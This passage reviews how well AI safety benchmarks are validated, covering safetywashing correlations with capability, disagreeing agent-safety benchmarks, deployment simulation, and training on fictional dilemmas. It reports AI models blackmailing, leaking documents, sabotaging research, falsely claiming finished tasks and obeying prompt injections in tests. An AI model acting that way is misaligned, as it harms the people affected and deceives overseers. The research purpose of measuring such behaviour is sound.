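The target also favours Ma and colleagues' benchmark over the two rivals in the comparison. They chose the target themselves, and it uses the same users' questions and criteria as the benchmark, with a language model as the judge. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and its PPO results were erratic. With one reward model it scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another, while the untrained policy scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in every area. Like *R-Align*, the paper reports no replication on other reward models.

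## How validation claims for safety evaluations have held up

Developers can check a reward model by training a chat model with it and measuring how good the answers are. A safety evaluation is meant to predict the harm a model causes when people use it, which is much harder to measure. Serious harm is rare, much of it goes unreported, and developers hope to prevent the worst kinds before any data on them exists. Nearly all validation studies therefore check whether the evaluation predicts results on a second test.

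Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 3 of every 100,000 responses. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has only a 3% chance of catching it, and a test would need about 100,000 prompts to have a 95% chance. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would still produce 3,000 such responses daily. Test designers address this by writing prompts that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, but then the measured failure rate depends on which prompts they write.

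Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely mainly on pass or fail rates. About 81% test only for risks their designers already knew about, and 68% use single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harm. Yu and colleagues call such scores proxies of proxies, because designers reduce a broad idea like safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Halving a toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

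One remedy they propose is to weight failures by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of one benchmark's prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a public collection of chats, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. Multiplying each topic's share of requests by the share of its test prompts that the model didn't refuse gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a figure equivalent to 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match their inputs.) These estimates differ by a factor of about 800, though the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it ignores severity, so it falls well short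 of measuring harm.

Developers rarely validate safety benchmarks against recorded harm. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers, and they report a general lack of validation against data on real incidents. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks said they often get no feedback on how others use their work. Those in industry said their companies don't use published benchmarks to make decisions. A benchmark could therefore stay in use for years without anyone noticing that it fails to predict harm.

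### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of safety benchmarks. They avoided the problem of unobserved harm by asking whether models' safety scores simply follow their general capability. If they do, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice that Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

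They built a capability score in three steps:

1. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model.
3. They used each model's value on that weighted sum as its capability score.

This single number captured 71% of the variance in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Ren and colleagues then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer. These are the results for chat models.

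| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Handling deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
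| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA tracks capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Training compute alone had similar correlations with those benchmarks.

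A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to how closely its scores track accuracy. Calibration measures, for example, are meant to test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One of them, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0.09, and one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better (lower) score.

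With 26 models, several benchmarks could belong in either half. The 95% interval for the correlation with capability runs from −0.07 to 0.64 for Discrim-Eval and from 0.32 to 0.84 for AdvGLUE. The true intervals are wider, because several models come from the same families. The models also range in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range tends to raise these correlations.

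WMDP shows strong negative correlations because it is a capability test scored in reverse. It asks questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model gets a better safety score by knowing less. A developer can't raise the score by training a bigger model, so Ren and colleagues don't consider the benchmark open to safetywashing. But ranking models by their WMDP safety scores would nearly order them from weakest to strongest.

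One objection to *Safetywashing* is that some kinds of safety should improve with capability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions, and a hospital that needs accurate answers benefits whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They expect more capable models to do better anyway on benchmarks that measure a real safety property and track capability, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling won't solve. That advice is about where to spend research effort, so TruthfulQA could still be a good predictor of false answers.

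The reply applies only to harm that comes from mistakes, since greater capability makes deliberate misuse more dangerous. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

Li and colleagues tested whether agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks:

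- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack called prompt injection.
- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. The reported W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Recalculating W from the published scores with the usual correction for ties gives 0.19, which is still no sign of agreement.

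This is good evidence that a developer can't use any one of these benchmarks to measure safety as a whole, but weak evidence that any of them is bad, because they mostly measure different risks. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure the same risk, and they couldn't be compared properly because InjecAgent hardly separated the models. Of the 11 models with complete results, ten scored exactly zero on it and the other scored 0.02.

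AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though these models had some of the best scores on AgentHarm. Li and colleagues consider this a real weakness because models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's environments. However, a scoring error that affected every environment would produce the same consistency.

In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues published a more detailed audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is safe. InjecAgent separated these older models well, with scores from 0.17 to 0.99, which suggests that it has become too easy for newer ones. But they had AgentDojo results for only five models, so they also couldn't check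 whether it agrees with InjecAgent, the other prompt-injection benchmark.

### How "unsafe" every time beats five models

R-Judge's official score is F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, yet its F1 was only 0.702.

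Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model labels as harmless, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0. It has the opposite fault to recall, because a program that always answers "safe" scores 1. Balanced accuracy averages specificity and recall, so both programs score 0.5.

The choice of score also changes what R-Judge seems to measure. The table gives R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, across 20 models. The last column gives its partial correlation across 18 models, controlling for capability, with good behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

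| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Adjusted correlation with good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.41 |

R-Judge appears to largely track capability when scored by F1, but not when scored by specificity. In the last column, the sign of the correlation also changes with the metric, although none of those four correlations is statistically significant.

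### Correlations that vanished with more models

Two correlations that looked strong early in the audit disappeared as Wang and colleagues added models.

| Correlation | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |

The first correlation suggested a trade-off: models that avoid harmful tasks also flag harmless records as dangerous. But it came from only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.95 to 0.31, so the data were also consistent with no trade-off. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

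The correlation of 0.02 is imprecise too. Its interval runs from −0.45 to 0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations between −0.22 and 0.39. A moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

The correlation of 0.85 would have been harder to dismiss at the time because its interval, 0.31 to 0.98, excludes zero. A team that stopped at nine models could have published it as a significant finding that R-Judge specificity measures general knowledge.

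The disagreement between AgentHarm and R-Judge is visible in individual models' scores, even without calculating a correlation. Among the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge specificity. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it cannot complete the tasks.

### The association that survived

Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with three outside measures. These were success at customer-service tasks, good behaviour in the blackmail and leak scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They adjusted for the average of each model's scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (Ren and colleagues had counted GPQA among the safety benchmarks, because its developers proposed it for research on supervising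 AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They found that it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.)

In the main comparison, which used specificity for R-Judge, only one of nine adjusted correlations was statistically significant. AgentHarm safety had an adjusted correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance across 19 models. When Wang and colleagues resampled by developer, the interval was 0.17 to 0.97.

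This result would survive a correction for nine tests if the models were independent. But the correlation mostly shows that two measures of the same thing agree, because both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues had seven language models sort the tests by what they measure, without seeing any results, and all seven put these two in the same category.

The result also leaves out two models without a valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

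The other eight results don't show that safety scores are useless, because with 18 models, a true correlation of 0.4 had only about a 35% chance of reaching significance. A true correlation would have to be 0.62 to have an 80% chance. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory. They wrote down their plans before each stage, but they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and outsiders can't verify the dates. They also ran each model only once on each benchmark.

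Adding 19 newer models to two of the comparisons partly updates Ren and colleagues' findings. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leak scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Including the newer models changed that correlation to −0.16. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 to 0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the link between capability and safety may not have changed in either comparison.

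The relationship also differed between developers. More capable models behaved better in the blackmail and leak scenarios among OpenAI's eight models (correlation 0.59) and Anthropic's five (0.71), but worse among Qwen's five (−0.90) and Mistral's four (−1.00). Each of these figures is very rough, but together they suggest that a correlation between safety and capability depends heavily on which developers' models a study includes.

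### Comparisons with behaviour in use

Developers can observe what their models do after release, so they can test an evaluation against something much closer to the real target. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Their method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

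1. Take a random sample of anonymised conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a language model check the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools.
4. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

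The baseline was Challenging Prompts, a more conventional OpenAI evaluation made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7, about as many as random guessing would.

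With 13 cases, the 95% intervals are wide (67% to 99% for the simulation and 29% to 77% for Challenging Prompts). Several cases also come from the same release, so they are not independent. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about conventional safety tests, because Challenging Prompts uses real users' prompts yet gave little indication of whether misbehaviour would become more common. OpenAI says it has already used deployment simulation to find blind spots in its traditional evaluations.

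Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. This is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model would also capture those differences. The researchers had committed in advance to testing whether the simulation beat that forecast for GPT-5.4, and it did not (p = 0.66). They had also predicted that it would beat Challenging Prompts, which it narrowly did (p = 0.047).

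The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it excludes the cases where the no-change forecast was most accurate.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, which mattered more than changes in what users asked.

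The target in this study is misbehaviour as judged by a language model, which is still not harm. The same judge produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so any misbehaviour it can't detect is missing from both.

Outsiders can't repeat the study, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. Across 19 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates in these responses had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11.

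They also ranked the five models on each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, once by the WildChat rate and once by the real rate, and the rank correlation averaged 0.57. This is a system-level correlation with behaviour in use, which is rare in safety research. A correlation of 0.57 over five models would mean little for one kind of misbehaviour, but an average that high over 18 is very unlikely to be chance. However, all five models come from one company. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as false claims about finished tasks, the method's errors were also about 37 times as large as for the rest.

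Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to test for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Across 11 models from several developers, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, general quality is a confounder, and the correlation is not evidence that either test predicts serious misbehaviour. They also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from release dates. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

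### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model is safer after training improves its score on a safety test. The test put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data.

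| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the original test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on that test. Training on the advice data did better on the audit, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas.

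Two of these models therefore had almost the same score on the dilemmas but behaved differently elsewhere. This violates Prentice's second requirement for surrogate endpoints, because predicting a model's behavior elsewhere requires knowing how its developer achieved the score as well as the score itself. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

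All the versions came from the same model, so size and family can't be confounders. But the experiments cover only a few models from one company, and the audit is itself a proxy for how models behave in use.

Kutasov and colleagues still think that training directly on a test makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem. They regard blackmail in a fictional dilemma as a symptom of a much broader fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind.
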